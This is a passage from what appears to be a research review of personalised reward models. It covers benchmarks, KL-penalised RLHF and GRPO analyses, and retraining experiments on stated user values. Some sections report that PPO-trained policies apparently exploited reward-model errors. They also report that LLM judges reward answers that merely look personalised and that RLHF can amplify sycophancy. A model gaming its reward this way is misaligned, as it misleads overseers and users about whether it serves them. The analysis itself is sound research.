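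Part of the drop occurs because hard pairs make up 38% of the user-specific set but only 26% of the general one. If the three difficulty levels were weighted equally in both sets, the drop would shrink from 6.2 to 3.9 points for INF-ORM and from 6.0 to 3.2 for GPT-4.1.

The dedicated reward models scored between 54% and 85% on the easy user-specific pairs, while the chat models scored between 87% and 91%. On the hard pairs, the best reward model and the best chat model both scored 70.2%. The persona should make the choice most obvious in the easy pairs, so we would expect models that make little use of it to be weak there.

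But a high score on these pairs would not prove that a model uses the persona either. In one easy example, a user asks what to consider to focus on their health. The correct answer recommends warming up before morning exercise in the park and taking breaks from sitting. The incorrect one recommends planning the day and putting urgent tasks first. A reward model could reject that answer because it doesn't answer the question, without knowing that this user exercises in the park.

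A default preference for longer answers can look like attention to the user, because personalised answers tend to contain more detail. Tao and colleagues had QRM rate how verbose each answer was. In the easy user-specific pairs, the answer rated more verbose was correct 84% of the time, and only one of the seven reward models beat that figure. Such a preference may be common. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) had a Skywork reward model rank 12 language models by its default scores. This ranking had a correlation of 0.43 with one made for users who want in-depth analysis, which the researchers take as a sign of bias towards length.

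Tao and colleagues tested chat and reasoning models with and without the persona, and the models were consistently more accurate with it. Their comparison does not include the dedicated reward models, so PersonaFeedback does not show how much of those models' 58% to 76% accuracy depends on the user's profile.

The chat and reasoning models gained almost nothing when given retrieved pieces of a user's history instead of the persona. For a user from northeast China who asked what to eat after skiing, the search returned notes on a fat-loss diet but not where the user came from. As with the raw profiles in Personalized RewardBench, the models did better with an explicit description of the user than when they had to infer one.

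### Choices that real users made

In PersonalRewardBench, the users themselves chose the answers they preferred. Ryan and colleagues took 1,338 pairs of answers from 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and 16,705 pairs from 723 participants in PRISM. They kept users with at least five pairs and questions on which tastes were likely to differ, then kept only the pairs on which five LLM judges strongly disagreed.

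This last filter lowers the scores of LLM judges by design. If five judges split three to two on a pair, either 60% or 40% of them are right. An average close to 50% on such pairs results from the selection and is not evidence that the judges disregard users.

The results below are for methods built on Llama 3.3 70B. The past choices are pairs of answers that the user has already compared, and the persona is a description that the language model infers from them.

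| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, no user information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| LLM judge with demographic facts | – | 53.9% |
| LLM judge with persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Fine-tuned reward model, no user information | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| Fine-tuned reward model with persona | 72.2% | 64.0% |

Information about the user's past choices raised the judge's accuracy by 5 points on Chatbot Arena and by almost 3 on PRISM. Demographic facts made no clear difference for the largest model, though they raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0%.

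Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy far more. Ryan and colleagues trained scalar reward models on the pooled choices of people who used the same platform, without identifying who made each choice. These models beat every LLM judge and every existing personalised method in the comparison. Adding a persona changed their accuracy by less than the margin of error. Even on pairs selected because LLM judges disagreed about them, the shared tastes of a platform's users predicted individual choices better than information about each individual did. A developer who wanted only the highest average accuracy would have little reason to model individuals.

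None of the methods in the table uses stated values, although PRISM contains some. Each participant wrote one or two sentences about what they most wanted from a language model. Ryan and colleagues used these statements to check the inferred personas. With the largest model, GPT-4o-mini judged that 56% of personas strongly matched their own user's statement, while 46% to 47% matched a random other user's. The small difference suggests that much of each persona would fit almost anyone. Giving the original statements to a reward model would test steerability more directly.

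Newer methods have raised the scores of LLM judges on this benchmark only modestly. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports accuracies of 62% to 66% on Chatbot Arena and 58% to 62% on PRISM for judges that use a persona to decide how to score answers. In the same tests, Ryan and colleagues' method reached 61% to 63% on Chatbot Arena and 55% to 58% on PRISM.

A gain of a few points could come from seeing more examples of the task. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) controls for this by comparing a judge that has seen an evaluator's own past judgements with one that has seen the same number from other evaluators. With only one example, the evaluator's own judgements gave almost no advantage, but the advantage grew as the number of examples increased. It was positive for 20 of 21 evaluators for helpfulness and 15 of 21 for harmlessness. These judges were therefore using something specific to the individual, though they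 had to infer it from examples.

### How well judges predict people

Most of these benchmarks rely on a third party to decide what the user would prefer, such as annotators in PersonaFeedback and language models in RMGAP. Comparisons with people's own ratings suggest caution about using language models for this. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could predict real users' satisfaction with personalised research reports, and found them unreliable whether they saw no examples, three or six.

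*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compares scores from reward models and LLM judges with human ratings of how well an answer was personalised. Reward models that the researchers trained for this task reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Stronger LLM judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did about as well. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so some of the error comes from the human ratings. The ratings also came from annotators rather than the user, who might have disagreed with all of them.

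Whether a model appears to work can depend on how the benchmark defines the correct answer. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) tested a small Qwen judge with a user persona on a headline-writing task and found that it was 49.9% accurate, no better than guessing. However, the correct headline in each pair was the one that shared more words with a reference text, so a judge could fail this test and still pick the headline that the user would like better.

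LLM judges may also reward answers for merely looking personalised. *APM* (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b rate answers for personalisation and found that superficial signs of it raised the scores even when the writer had no information about the user. An answer could score higher, for example, by opening with a remark about the user's supposed interests. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to add these remarks without adapting its advice.

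APM avoids the problem by making each simulated user equally likely to reward an answer for following any given principle of style or for going against it. A policy that ignores the user therefore has an expected score of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, whatever the judge's biases. This extends the idea behind reversal pairs to newly written answers. The same approach would work for PersonaFeedback if annotators found a second user for each pair who would prefer the other answer. Always choosing the more verbose answer would then score 50% instead of 84%.

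## Optimisation experiments: what a policy learns from such a reward

Users see a policy's answers rather than a reward model's rankings. The policy often receives the user's stated values even when the reward model does not, so it can still adapt its answers to those values after training on scores that ignore them. How much it still adapts depends on how strongly the scores change the policy.

### The effect of a reward that ignores the user

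The penalty that RLHF applies for straying from the starting model discourages a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the training objective with this penalty. With the user's statement u written in, training maximises the average, over the policy's own answers, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x, u) / π_ref(y | x, u)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so developers call this a KL penalty. The best possible policy is

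π(y | x, u) = π_ref(y | x, u) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x, u)

This formula adds u to the one from Christian and colleagues' audit and divides the reward by β instead of multiplying it by β. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes training as something that "tilts" the starting model towards high-reward answers. The tilt is the same for every user, so u affects the answer only through the starting model.

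In the earlier example of two replies to a short story, *a* lists the faults bluntly and *b* softens them with praise. User A asks for bluntness and User B for gentleness. Before training, the model writes *a* 70% of the time for User A and 30% of the time for User B. The reward model ignores both requests and scores *b* higher by 0.5. With β at 0.2, training divides the odds of *a* by exp(0.5 / 0.2), or about 12, for both users.

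| Chance of the blunt reply | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 30% |
| Trained with β = 1 | 59% | 21% |
| Trained with β = 0.2 | 16% | 3% |
| Trained with β = 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 0.3% | practically 0% |

At every value of β, User A's odds of getting *a* are 5.4 times User B's, the same ratio as before training. The statement's effect on the log-odds is therefore unchanged, but once β falls below about 0.59, the reward outweighs it and User A mostly gets the wrong reply.

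Best-of-N needs no training and can be harsher. User A receives *a* only if all 16 samples are blunt, which has a probability of 0.7^16, or about 0.3%. With four samples, the number Meta drew for each prompt, the probability is 24%.

Repeated training also strengthens the tilt. Some developers periodically reset the reference model in the penalty to the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of this should act like one round with a penalty of β/k, so two rounds at 0.2 would give User A the 1.5% in the table. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a weaker penalty.

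A model that follows the user more consistently before training loses less of that behaviour during training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies when training makes a model more likely to agree with its users, derives a formula for the change in a behaviour's probability. The formula includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability, and this factor is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1. If the starting model wrote *a* for User A 99% of the time, the policy trained with β at 0.2 would still write it 89% of the time.

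The same theorem applies to kinds of answer as well as single answers. Training changes the odds between two kinds according to each kind's average of exp(r/β), which gives great weight to the highest scores, so average scores can mislead. Suppose every blunt reply scores 1, while nine in ten gentle replies score 0.8 and the tenth scores 2. The gentle replies average only 0.92, but with β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds of a gentle reply relative to a blunt one by about 15.

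Optimisation can also exaggerate a majority's preference. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, 70 preferred *b* and the fitted reward gap was 0.85. A policy that starts at even odds and trains with β at 1 writes *b* 70% of the time, matching the annotators. With β at 0.2, it writes *b* about 99% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) adds that even with β at 1, a starting model that favours one answer shifts the result away from the reward model's preferences.

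A reward model that responds only partly to the user could do much better. Suppose User A's request shifts the score gap by 0.4 towards *a*. The reward model would still score *b* higher by 0.1, so it would fail on this reversal pair. But the policy trained with β at 0.2 would write *a* for User A 59% of the time, because the starting model's preference for *a* outweighs the remaining gap. Any shift above 0.33 keeps *a* the more likely reply.

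### What group-relative training cancels

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, judges each answer against other answers to the same prompt. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, give the formula. The policy writes a group of answers, the reward model gives answer i a score R_i, and the algorithm computes

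advantage of answer i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose four replies to User A score 3, 2, 2 and 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the reward model adds five points to every reply because User A asked for bluntness, the scores become 8, 7, 7 and 6, but the advantages stay the same. Any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt and the user cancels in this way. It would also cancel in the KL-penalised optimum, through the normalising term Z. Training would therefore cancel most of the racial and gender differences that Demir and colleagues measured.

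Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. Replies that score 2.03, 2.02, 2.02 and 2.01 get practically the same advantages as replies that score 3, 2, 2 and 1. If a group contains only replies *a* and *b*, and nothing else affects their scores, the advantages depend on which reply scores higher, not on the size of the gap. User A's request could then shrink the gap from 0.5 to 0.1 without changing the update. In practice, other differences among the replies also spread the scores, so shrinking the gap would have some effect. The reward model's partial response to the user's request still affects the policy less under GRPO than the KL formula suggests.

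The cancellation is exact only if every answer in a group comes from the same prompt and user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Correctness to Preference* that when a group pools several users, the pooled mean is a poor baseline for each of them. If one user's answers average a reward of 0.8 and another's average 0.3, the pooled mean is 0.55, so the first user's ordinary answers look good and the second's look bad. In the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, an offset shared by all of one user's answers adds noise but favours none of them on average. Practical algorithms also limit the size of each update, so the noise may do lasting harm.

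Wang and colleagues proposed replacing the group's mean and standard deviation with running figures for users with similar preferences. In one test, a model with 8 billion parameters had to pick which of four films a person watched next, and the change raised its accuracy from 63.8% to 65.8%. The reward already depended on the user, since the correct film was the one that person watched. A better baseline can help a policy learn from such a reward, but it can't add the user's preferences to a reward that lacks them.

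### When a policy would stop using the statement

An unconditional scorer gives the policy no incentive to use u, but it doesn't directly penalise using it. For u to have no effect at all on the answer to a prompt, the KL penalty must be absent or vanishingly weak, one answer must score strictly higher than all the others, and training must continue until the policy has converged on that answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that, without a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the highest-scoring answer a probability of 1. Users A and B would then receive identical text, provided the starting model could have written it for both.

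Real training rarely meets these conditions in full. Most open questions have many answers with nearly equal scores, and the policy can still use the user's statement to choose among them. For example, a policy trained to review stories gently could focus on plot for a writer who says that plot matters most to her.

The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real policy is a single network that handles all of them. Training on thousands of prompts where the gentle reply wins might make the policy gentler in general, so that it responds less to requests for bluntness elsewhere. Or it might still follow such requests on topics that the training did not cover. Only experiments can show which happens.

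### Training against six reward models

*Personalized RewardBench* used six of the scalar reward models from its benchmark to select answers from a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and to train it. The reward models were not given the user's profile or rubric. In one experiment, the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. In the other, the policy was trained on the reward model's scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the KL penalty set to zero. A larger Qwen model then scored the answers from 0 to 1 against each user's rubric.

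| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Rubric score, best-of-16 | Rubric score, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| Policy without a reward model | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

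Best-of-16 improved the rubric score by 32% to 66%, depending on which of the six reward models was used. Selecting answers by default norms therefore gave these users more of what they wanted on average, as expected from the overlap between personal and general criteria.

PPO results varied much more. Two reward models more than doubled the policy's score, while two others lowered it. The policy trained on InternLM2-20B scored below 0.01 in two of the three subject areas. Such low scores suggest that the policy had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, which a KL penalty is meant to prevent.

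The experiments give weak evidence that accuracy on the benchmark predicts how well a reward model will steer a policy, although the researchers conclude that it does. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With only six models, a random ordering would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time. The researchers respond that they measured each accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs of answers. That makes each accuracy precise, but the comparison still includes six models.

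Most of the mismatch comes from one model, InternLM2-1.8B, which was barely better than chance on the benchmark but produced the second-best policy in both experiments. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The data are compatible with either a strong relationship that has one exception or hardly any relationship.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. The Qwen judge and human annotators preferred the same answer in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the researchers had built those pairs to differ sharply on the rubric. Two answers from a small policy are likely to differ more subtly.

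These runs also do not test the derivation's main prediction. They compare policies by average user satisfaction, and no two users in them ask the same question but state opposite values. The runs therefore cannot show whether training weakened the policy's response to what a user says.

### Reward accuracy and what the policy writes

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, asked whether a reward model that ranks one person's preferences accurately also helps a policy write what that person wants. They tested reward-guided decoding, which adjusts the policy's output without training it. At each step, the system takes the likeliest next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

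log π(token) + λ × reward

where the reward is the score of the text so far with that token added. This resembles the KL formula with λ in place of 1/β, applied one token at a time. One weakness is that a reward model that learned to judge complete answers now has to judge fragments.

The reward models learned about each user from the user's past choices, so this is not a test of stated values. Rezk and colleagues measured each model's pairwise accuracy and what they call policy accuracy, which is how often the combined score above favoured the answer the user preferred.

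The two measures were only weakly related. On TLDR, a dataset of short summaries, Kendall's τ between them ranged from 0.08 to 0.31, depending on policy size. On PRISM it ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. A developer who used the more accurate of two reward models would get the better policy about 54% of the time if τ were 0.08, and about 65% of the time if it were 0.31. Each correlation is based on only eight methods, so these values are uncertain too.

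On TLDR, LoRE, which represents each user as a blend of a few shared reward functions, was 83% accurate on its own and 81% accurate when it guided a policy. The accuracy of a method that trains a separate small network for each user fell from 77% to between 50% and 55%. Without any reward, the policy assigned a higher probability to the preferred summary 62% to 65% of the time, so adding the reward from the per-user networks made the ranking worse.

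To see what the policies would write, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, where the task is to write a title for a researcher's abstract and the correct answer is the title the researcher chose. They compared reward-guided decoding with a prompt containing eight of the researcher's past preferences, selected for their similarity to the new abstract. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap between the generated title and the researcher's on a scale from 0 to 100.

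| Policy size (parameters) | No user information | Best reward-guided method | Retrieved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 48.9 |

Reward guidance was slightly better for the two small policies, and examples were better for the two larger ones. In terms of the KL formula, the examples act through the starting model's response to its context, which gets stronger as models grow. Some of the gain from examples may have little to do with the individual researcher, because the eight examples also show what academic titles look like. The experiment did not compare a researcher's own examples with another researcher's.

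Large differences in ranking accuracy barely affected the titles. With the largest policy, three reward models with accuracies of 66%, 67% and 85% produced ROUGE-1 scores within 0.05 points of one another. Their rewards may hardly have changed the policy's choice of words.

Rezk and colleagues also showed that a common test can hide such a failure. They used each reward model to compare the titles it had guided with titles written without guidance. GenARM, a non-personalised reward model, scored its guided titles higher in 99.8% of cases with the largest policy, although these were slightly further from the real titles than the unguided ones were. A rising reward during training is therefore poor evidence that a policy is serving its users better.

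### Assistants that receive a user's values

Researchers have also given value profiles to released assistants, which have already had pretraining, supervised tuning and usually preference training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire, which measures how much a person prioritises each of 19 values, such as tradition, security and achievement. From 959 US respondents, they chose 152 with very different priorities. They asked assistants for advice on dilemmas in which two values conflict.

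A separate language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the resulting ranking of values with the ranking in the user's profile, counting only values relevant to the dilemma. The table shows the average Spearman correlation.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Demographic facts | 0.13 | 0.07 |
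| Full profile of 19 values | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Only the relevant values | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The assistants clearly responded to the profiles, and they responded more when the researchers picked out the relevant values for them. To choose these values, the system multiplied each value's importance to the user by its relevance to the question. For example, tradition would score 1.2 if its importance was 1.2 and it was fully relevant, while security would score 0.2 if its importance was 0.4 and it was half relevant. The prompt named the two highest-scoring values as priorities and also listed relevant values that mattered little to the user. As with the reward models in EVALUESTEER, part of the difficulty seems to be finding the right values in a longer profile.

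Human readers noticed a smaller change. When 51 participants rated how strongly the answers expressed the relevant values, naming those values raised the ratings from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The automatic ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.48, so the scores in the table are approximate.

The assistants were hardest to steer for users who put power, status or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conjecture that these priorities conflict with the models' cautious and prosocial defaults. Retraining could move the answers further. The correlation rose to 0.52 when they used DPO to train a small add-on to Llama for each value and also named the relevant values in the prompt.

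In a side result on generative reward models, they had GPT-4o judge the logic of each answer and told it not to reward or penalise the answer's stance. With only the prompt changed, answers for users with personally focused values scored 3.68 out of 5, against 3.86 for users with socially focused values. The researchers suspect that the judge marked the lower-scoring answers down for their values, although the arguments may also have been weaker. Using such a judge as a reward would train the policy away from what the first group of users wanted.

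Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied value conflicts over ten-turn conversations in *Model vs. User*. A language model played the user and argued for one side of a trade-off, either independence versus security or concern for others versus power. The researchers estimated each assistant's leaning from its internal activations. Without steering, all three assistants leaned towards independence and concern for others, though two of them leaned only weakly towards concern for others.

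When only the simulated user pushed, the assistants generally moved in the user's direction. The push reversed their average leaning from concern for others to power, but it did not reverse their stronger leaning toward independence over security. Similarly, a user's stated values reverse a reward model's default preference only if they shift its scores by more than the default gap.

The researchers also steered the assistants one way, through a system prompt or by altering their activations, while the user pushed the other way. In 39 of 48 such comparisons, whichever of the two matched the assistant's default leaning won. Some effects also faded. When the system prompt and the user both pushed an 8-billion-parameter Llama towards power, it moved that way for three or four turns, but by the seventh it had returned to favouring concern for others. The measure of leaning is only moderately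 accurate, and the researchers did not check it against human judgements of the conversations.

Other work also finds a partial response. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, shifted the values expressed by a variant of Wizard-Vicuna, an older open model, by changing only its prompt. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) asked a range of models to express values at different intensities and found three patterns of response, so a result from one assistant may not hold for another.

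None of these experiments isolates the effect of a reward model. An assistant might fail to follow a user's priorities because of its pretraining text, the example answers in supervised tuning or the rewards in later training, and a test of the finished assistant measures their combined effect. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 106 language models and found that many keep certain stances despite instructions to change them. The paper attributes the models' narrow range of values to alignment training, but it also reports that this training fails to overwrite each model's underlying preferences, which would point to an earlier cause. An earlier cause is plausible for at least some defaults, because Christian and colleagues found that Llama and Gemma differed before any preference training.

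## Retraining experiments: whether reward models can learn to apply stated values, and at what cost

Tests of existing reward models show that many respond only partly to a user's stated values, but not the reason. The cause may be the training labels, or the model may lack the capacity to interpret a value and apply it to two answers. Retraining helps distinguish these explanations. A researcher takes an existing reward model, keeps its size and design, and trains it on comparisons whose labels change with the user's statement. If the model then applies statements it never saw in training, the original model had the capacity but lacked the right training data.

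### One reversal pair in training

Pitis and colleagues give an example from Reasonable Preference Reversal, their dataset of reversal pairs. The prompt is to write an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Essay A covers nutrition and history, and essay B covers the economics of the pizza industry. One user's criterion is that the essay include nutritional facts and historical data, and the other's is that it discuss the economic impact.

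Let d be the default gap in favour of A, and suppose that each criterion shifts the gap by s towards the essay that meets it. The gap in favour of A is then d + s under the nutrition criterion and d − s under the economic one. If the labels follow the criteria, the Bradley-Terry loss for the two records is

L = −ln σ(d + s) − ln σ(s − d)

and its slopes are

∂L/∂d = σ(s + d) − σ(s − d)

∂L/∂s = −[1 − σ(s + d)] − [1 − σ(s − d)]

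Training shrinks the default gap d whenever d is positive, because the slope for d is then positive. It also increases the shift s, since the slope for s is always negative.

Suppose the reward model starts with d = 1 and s = 0.3, so it prefers A under both criteria. The slopes are 0.45 for d and −0.88 for s. One training step of size 1 subtracts each slope from its variable. The table compares the result with what happens if annotators ignore the criteria and prefer A both times.

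| | d | s | Nutrition criterion | Economic criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 0.30 | A ahead by 1.30 | A ahead by 0.70 |
| Labels follow the criteria | 0.55 | 1.18 | A ahead by 1.73 | B ahead by 0.64 |
| Annotators prefer A both times | 1.55 | 0.18 | A ahead by 1.73 | A ahead by 1.36 |

The essays and criteria are the same in both cases. The one label that differs determines whether the model learns to use the criterion or disregard it. A real network cannot adjust d and s freely for each pair, because the same weights produce every score, so the example shows only the direction in which the labels tend to move d and s.

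### Training on reversed preferences

Pitis and colleagues built the dataset from 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two criteria and two good answers, so that each criterion favoured a different answer. It also wrote a scenario for each criterion that implies the criterion without stating it. Filtering left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, with no prompts in common. In blind checks of 100 comparisons of each type, the researchers agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

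They then retrained Mistral RM, a scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters, on about 34,000 comparisons. Some 20,000 came from the new dataset, and the rest were ordinary comparisons with a generic context such as "Overall quality". On a single comparison, the model can lower its loss by widening the score gap that its default norms already produce, just as it can by using the stated criterion. But because the training set includes one randomly drawn side of each reversal pair, the default norms should favour the labelled answer only about half the time, so a model that relies on those norms will not predict new labels.

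The table shows pairwise accuracy before and after retraining. *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced Multifaceted Bench, in which the context is a system prompt that describes what a user values. The user profiles are five descriptions of fictional people's tastes, each a paragraph long, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the answer that each person would prefer.

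| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal pairs with a criterion | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversal pairs with a scenario | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Reversal-pair prompts relabelled for user profiles | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 67.9% | 78.7% |
| RewardBench, no context | 81.8% | 83.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, no context | 77.6% | 77.2% |

The model improved a lot on reversal pairs, but partly because the test items came from the same process as the training items. Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that the model learned to apply new preferences, because other researchers built it. Retraining hardly changed general accuracy.

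The profiles also show that default norms conflict with some users' preferences. One fictional user likes creative and narrative answers, and the retrained model agreed with this user's choices only 31% of the time without the profile, compared with 82% with it.

In the same paper, Pitis and colleagues tested the role of the data more directly by retraining the same starting model on 40,000 comparisons from the Preference Collection, the training set for Preference Bench. The written criteria in these comparisons seldom change which answer is better. Accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell from 67.9% to 64.1%, whereas training on reversal pairs and ordinary comparisons had raised it to 78.7%, even though both retrained models had seen many written criteria. This fits the theory that a reward model learns to use a statement only when the labels vary with it, although the two datasets also differ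 in other ways, such as the kinds of prompts.

Retraining can teach a small model to apply stated criteria on familiar material, but a larger model generalizes better. A Gemma-based reward model with only 2 billion parameters rose from 76.1% to 96.8% on reversal pairs with a criterion, above the 7-billion-parameter model's score before retraining. On Multifaceted Bench, it rose from 59.7% to 68.1%, well short of the larger model's 78.7%. Size also helped models without this retraining. On reversal pairs with a criterion, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 scored 85.0% at 8 billion parameters and 92.5% at 70 billion.

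These reversal pairs are easier than many conflicts between values. The researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to avoid criteria that were direct opposites, so two criteria, such as nutrition and economics, can both matter to the same reader, and one essay could cover both. The criteria can also share words with the answers. In the pizza example, the economic criterion mentions "economic impact", and only essay B uses "economic". A model could choose correctly by matching words, which would not help it decide between a wedding and a promise to a congregation.

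The retrained model also did much worse when the context strongly conflicted with its default norms. Pitis and colleagues told reward models that they wanted bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. The retrained model still preferred the better answer 29% of the time on Preference Bench, down from 51% before retraining, and 52% of the time on Chatbot Arena, down from 65%. If it had fully reversed its default rankings, these figures would have been about 9% and 23%.

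The training data may explain this result. Both answers in each reversal pair were meant to be good, so the default gaps were probably smaller than those between good and bad answers. This kind of retraining may therefore help less than the 98.5% suggests when a user's stated values favour an answer that most annotators would dislike.

### Training a policy on thousands of system messages

Lee and colleagues applied a similar idea mainly to the policy. They started with about 66,000 instructions and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system messages for each, each describing a different combination of user values, such as a preference for code over explanation. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote an answer to suit each message. The researchers trained Mistral 7B on the resulting 197,000 examples and called the model Janus. They tested it with 921 new system messages, and GPT-4 Turbo scored each answer from 1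 to 5 against a rubric.

Janus scored 4.17, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned model scored 3.93. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of stated values, because Janus was trained on answers from a much stronger model. Lee and colleagues therefore trained more versions of Janus to separate the effect of the answers from that of the system messages.

| System messages in training | Answers in training | Score with new system messages | MT-Bench, general quality (out of 10) |
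|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| A standard message | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Suited to varied values | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Varied values | Suited to varied values | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The last two versions trained on the same kind of answers, but only one was given the values those answers were meant to suit. Including the values raised the score by 0.16.

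The scoring tests steerability only loosely. Janus's score fell only slightly when the researchers removed the system messages during testing, so an answer written without the user's values could still meet most of the rubric. The benefit of the system messages may also be larger than 0.16 points if much of the rubric rewards general quality.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model. For each instruction, they took one system message and labelled the answer written for it as better than an answer written for a different system message. When this model picked the best of 64 answers from a version of Janus, the score rose from 4.14 to 4.28. They did not compare it with an ordinary reward model picking from the same answers, so some of the gain could come from picking answers that are better regardless of the system message.

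Training on varied values did not reduce Janus's general helpfulness or make it more toxic than Mistral's instruction-tuned model. On RealToxicityPrompts, a test designed to provoke toxic text, Janus's probability of producing such text was 6%, compared with 11% for Mistral's model. However, every system message in the training set included a value related to harmlessness, so the results do not show what happens when a user's values conflict with harmlessness.

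### Reward models that take written principles

These 2024 experiments used synthetic data and mostly small models. Later work also used synthetic data but moved towards models that reason before they judge. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a generative reward model to rank a list of answers according to a principle written in plain language. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, used 150 for training and kept 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. Four language models supplied the correct rankings by consensus, and human annotators checked those in the benchmark.

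Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, rewarding it for rankings and scores close to the consensus. The table shows the share of answer pairs on RABench that each version ranked correctly.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |
| Full training | 81.9% |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |
| Trained to imitate example judgements, without GRPO | 62.3% |
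| Full training, but no written reasoning when judging | 73.9% |

The model trained without principles relied on default norms and was right about two thirds of the time, because some answers are better under almost any principle. Three scalar reward models did about as well, scoring between 63% and 71%. Using principles therefore added about 14.5 points to the full model's score, much less than that score's distance from 50%. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than the full model, at 82.5%, but it was also one of the four models that supplied the rankings.

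The training method mattered as well as the data. Training the model to imitate example judgements made it less accurate than it was before training, even though the examples covered the same principles. Yu and colleagues suggest that imitation led it to memorise. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training worked for Pitis and colleagues, so GRPO is not essential for every reward model. Written reasoning accounts for eight points here, and chain of thought also helped some judges in EVALUESTEER.

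On RM-Bench, a general test of reward models, Yu and colleagues gave the model a principle that put factual accuracy ahead of style. It scored 86.4% overall, up from 75.0% for Qwen3-8B. In the safety category it scored 90.2%, above Qwen3-8B's 84.4% but below the 96.0% scored by a scalar Skywork model. Training on principles therefore did not make this model less accurate on safety, but a developer who switched to it from the Skywork model would lose almost six points in that category.

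Another experiment used the reward model to train a policy under a single principle, that the policy should refuse harmful requests gently and refuse harmless ones less often. Compared with a policy trained on the Skywork model's scores, the new policy refused slightly fewer harmless requests and more often offered alternatives when it refused. This shows that a written principle can influence a policy's behavior through the reward model's scores. But the principle was the same for every prompt, so the experiment resembles a developer setting new default norms more than a user stating values.

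Existing human-labelled tests of written principles cover few values. *RLBFF* (2025) assembled training data with 1,414 distinct principles and introduced PrincipleBench, which has 487 comparisons on which three annotators agreed. The benchmark's principles concern faults such as repetition, missing information and awkward phrasing, which almost any user would dislike.

### Varying the principles throughout training

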